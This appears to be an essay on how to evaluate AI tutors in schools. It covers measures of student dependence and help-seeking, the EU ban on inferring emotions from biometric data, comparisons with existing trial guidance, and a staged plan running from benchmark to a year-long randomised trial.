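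Students who use an AI tutor may also ask people for help less often. Teachers can tally who comes to them with a question during one week each month, and students can report who they last asked about their maths. A fall isn't necessarily bad. Ruben may have stopped asking his teacher because the AI answered his small questions. It is worrying if he also stops taking her the questions the AI couldn't answer, or stops talking to his classmates about the work.

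Dependence is the hardest to separate from success, since a student who comes back unprompted every evening counts as a good result in the first row of the table of measures. Researchers could schedule a week without the tutor, tell students in advance, and see what they do. Students who have found the tutor useful should carry on with a textbook or ask somebody, while those who do no maths until it returns have come to rely on it. Long late-night sessions that drift away from schoolwork are another warning sign. Before a trial starts, researchers should set the level of dependence at which they will stop it or change the tutor.

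### What EU law rules out

Some developers would prefer to measure engagement through a webcam. The EU has banned inferring students' emotions this way since 2 February 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

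According to EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning, schools may not use emotion recognition to judge students' attention or motivation, but they may track eye movements during an exam if the system doesn't infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban's medical exception doesn't cover monitoring students' stress for their own good.

The ban does not cover written text, so researchers may classify thousands of messages by the emotion they express. Using the rhythm of a student's typing is riskier, because it is a behavioural characteristic. Logging that a student typed nothing for five minutes should be fine as long as nobody uses AI to infer an emotion from it.

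What counts as "education" is less clear. The law firm CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course among the examples outside the ban, while the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering distance learning. The same voice tutor might be lawful when a family buys it and unlawful when a school assigns it, so a trial in schools should leave out emotion detection. The trial would lose little, since every measure in the table works without a camera.

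### How existing guidance compares

Google DeepMind and Fab AI released a playbook in June 2026 to help others run faster trials. In their own trials, they register plans in advance, assign classes at random, use outside test writers and get results within months. For testing relational functions, the weak point of this approach is how it treats attendance. Fab AI's plan for Lucknow uses the hours students spend in Gemini lessons to calculate the effect of exposure, and its only primary outcome is science achievement. The plan includes no measure of whether students would return on their own or feel connected to anybody.

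That suits a trial of teacher-led lessons. But it makes it misleading for Ghahramani to compare the 69% of Sierra Leone students who reached the planned hours with the 5% typical of voluntary software. Those students were in a timetabled maths class with a teacher, and every school had a monitor who charged the devices. Google and Fab AI themselves credit the teachers with providing the "relational foundation" for learning. Ghahramani writes that later trials will look more closely at "relational intelligence".

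The Center for Global Development's framework comes closer to what a relational test needs. It separates four levels of evaluation: whether the AI performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether it improves their lives. Its minimum measure of continued use is the share of people who use a product repeatedly, which doesn't distinguish students who wanted to return from those prompted by repeated phone notifications.

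*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard framework for judging experiments and adds transparency and repeatability to it. Claims about "engagement" are weakest on the framework's test of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what researchers say it does.

Alicea and McCormick (2026), in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, argue that traditional trials are too slow for products that change this fast, and that researchers should build evidence in stages, studying how a tool works before asking whether it works. That order is right, but quick studies can't show what a student still knows at the end of the school year or whether he still turns up, so the last stage has to be long.

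### From benchmark to school year

| Stage | Length | Students | What to measure | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Days | None | Correct maths, answers given away, replies to upset students | Experts find no dangerous replies |
| Observed pilot | Three weeks | About 30 | Where students stop, how they understand the scales | Students know it is an AI and can use it unaided |
| Test of prompts | Six weeks | About 120 per group | Attendance, return, help sought after errors | Attendance rises and effort alone doesn't fall |
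| Four-group trial | One term | About 160 per group | The same, plus relatedness and harm | The AI keeps enough students, including struggling ones |
| Year-long trial | A school year, with a test a term later | At least 230 per group | Learning without the tutor, attendance, who left | – |

The group sizes assume that researchers assign students individually. If they assign whole classes instead, the groups must be larger. The group size of 160 in the four-group trial allows for three comparisons of attendance. Groups of 230 would detect a gap as large as the hypothetical one, but detecting smaller differences, or showing that an AI is no worse than a person, would take a much larger trial. To save money, the year-long trial could drop the arrangements that did worst the previous term and keep the human tutor, the best version of the AI, and the AI alone.

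The AI tutor should not change during the trial. Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened halfway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, and the Sierra Leone students moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of their trial. Google and Fab AI chose to allow the Gemini change because ordinary classes get updates too. The Center for Global Development recommends freezing the version, or testing a small number of versions and labelling each one in the data. Freezing seems better when the trial is testing the tutor's manner. An update that doesn't affect the maths can still make a tutor chattier or colder, and a student who has worked with it since September might notice before the researchers do.
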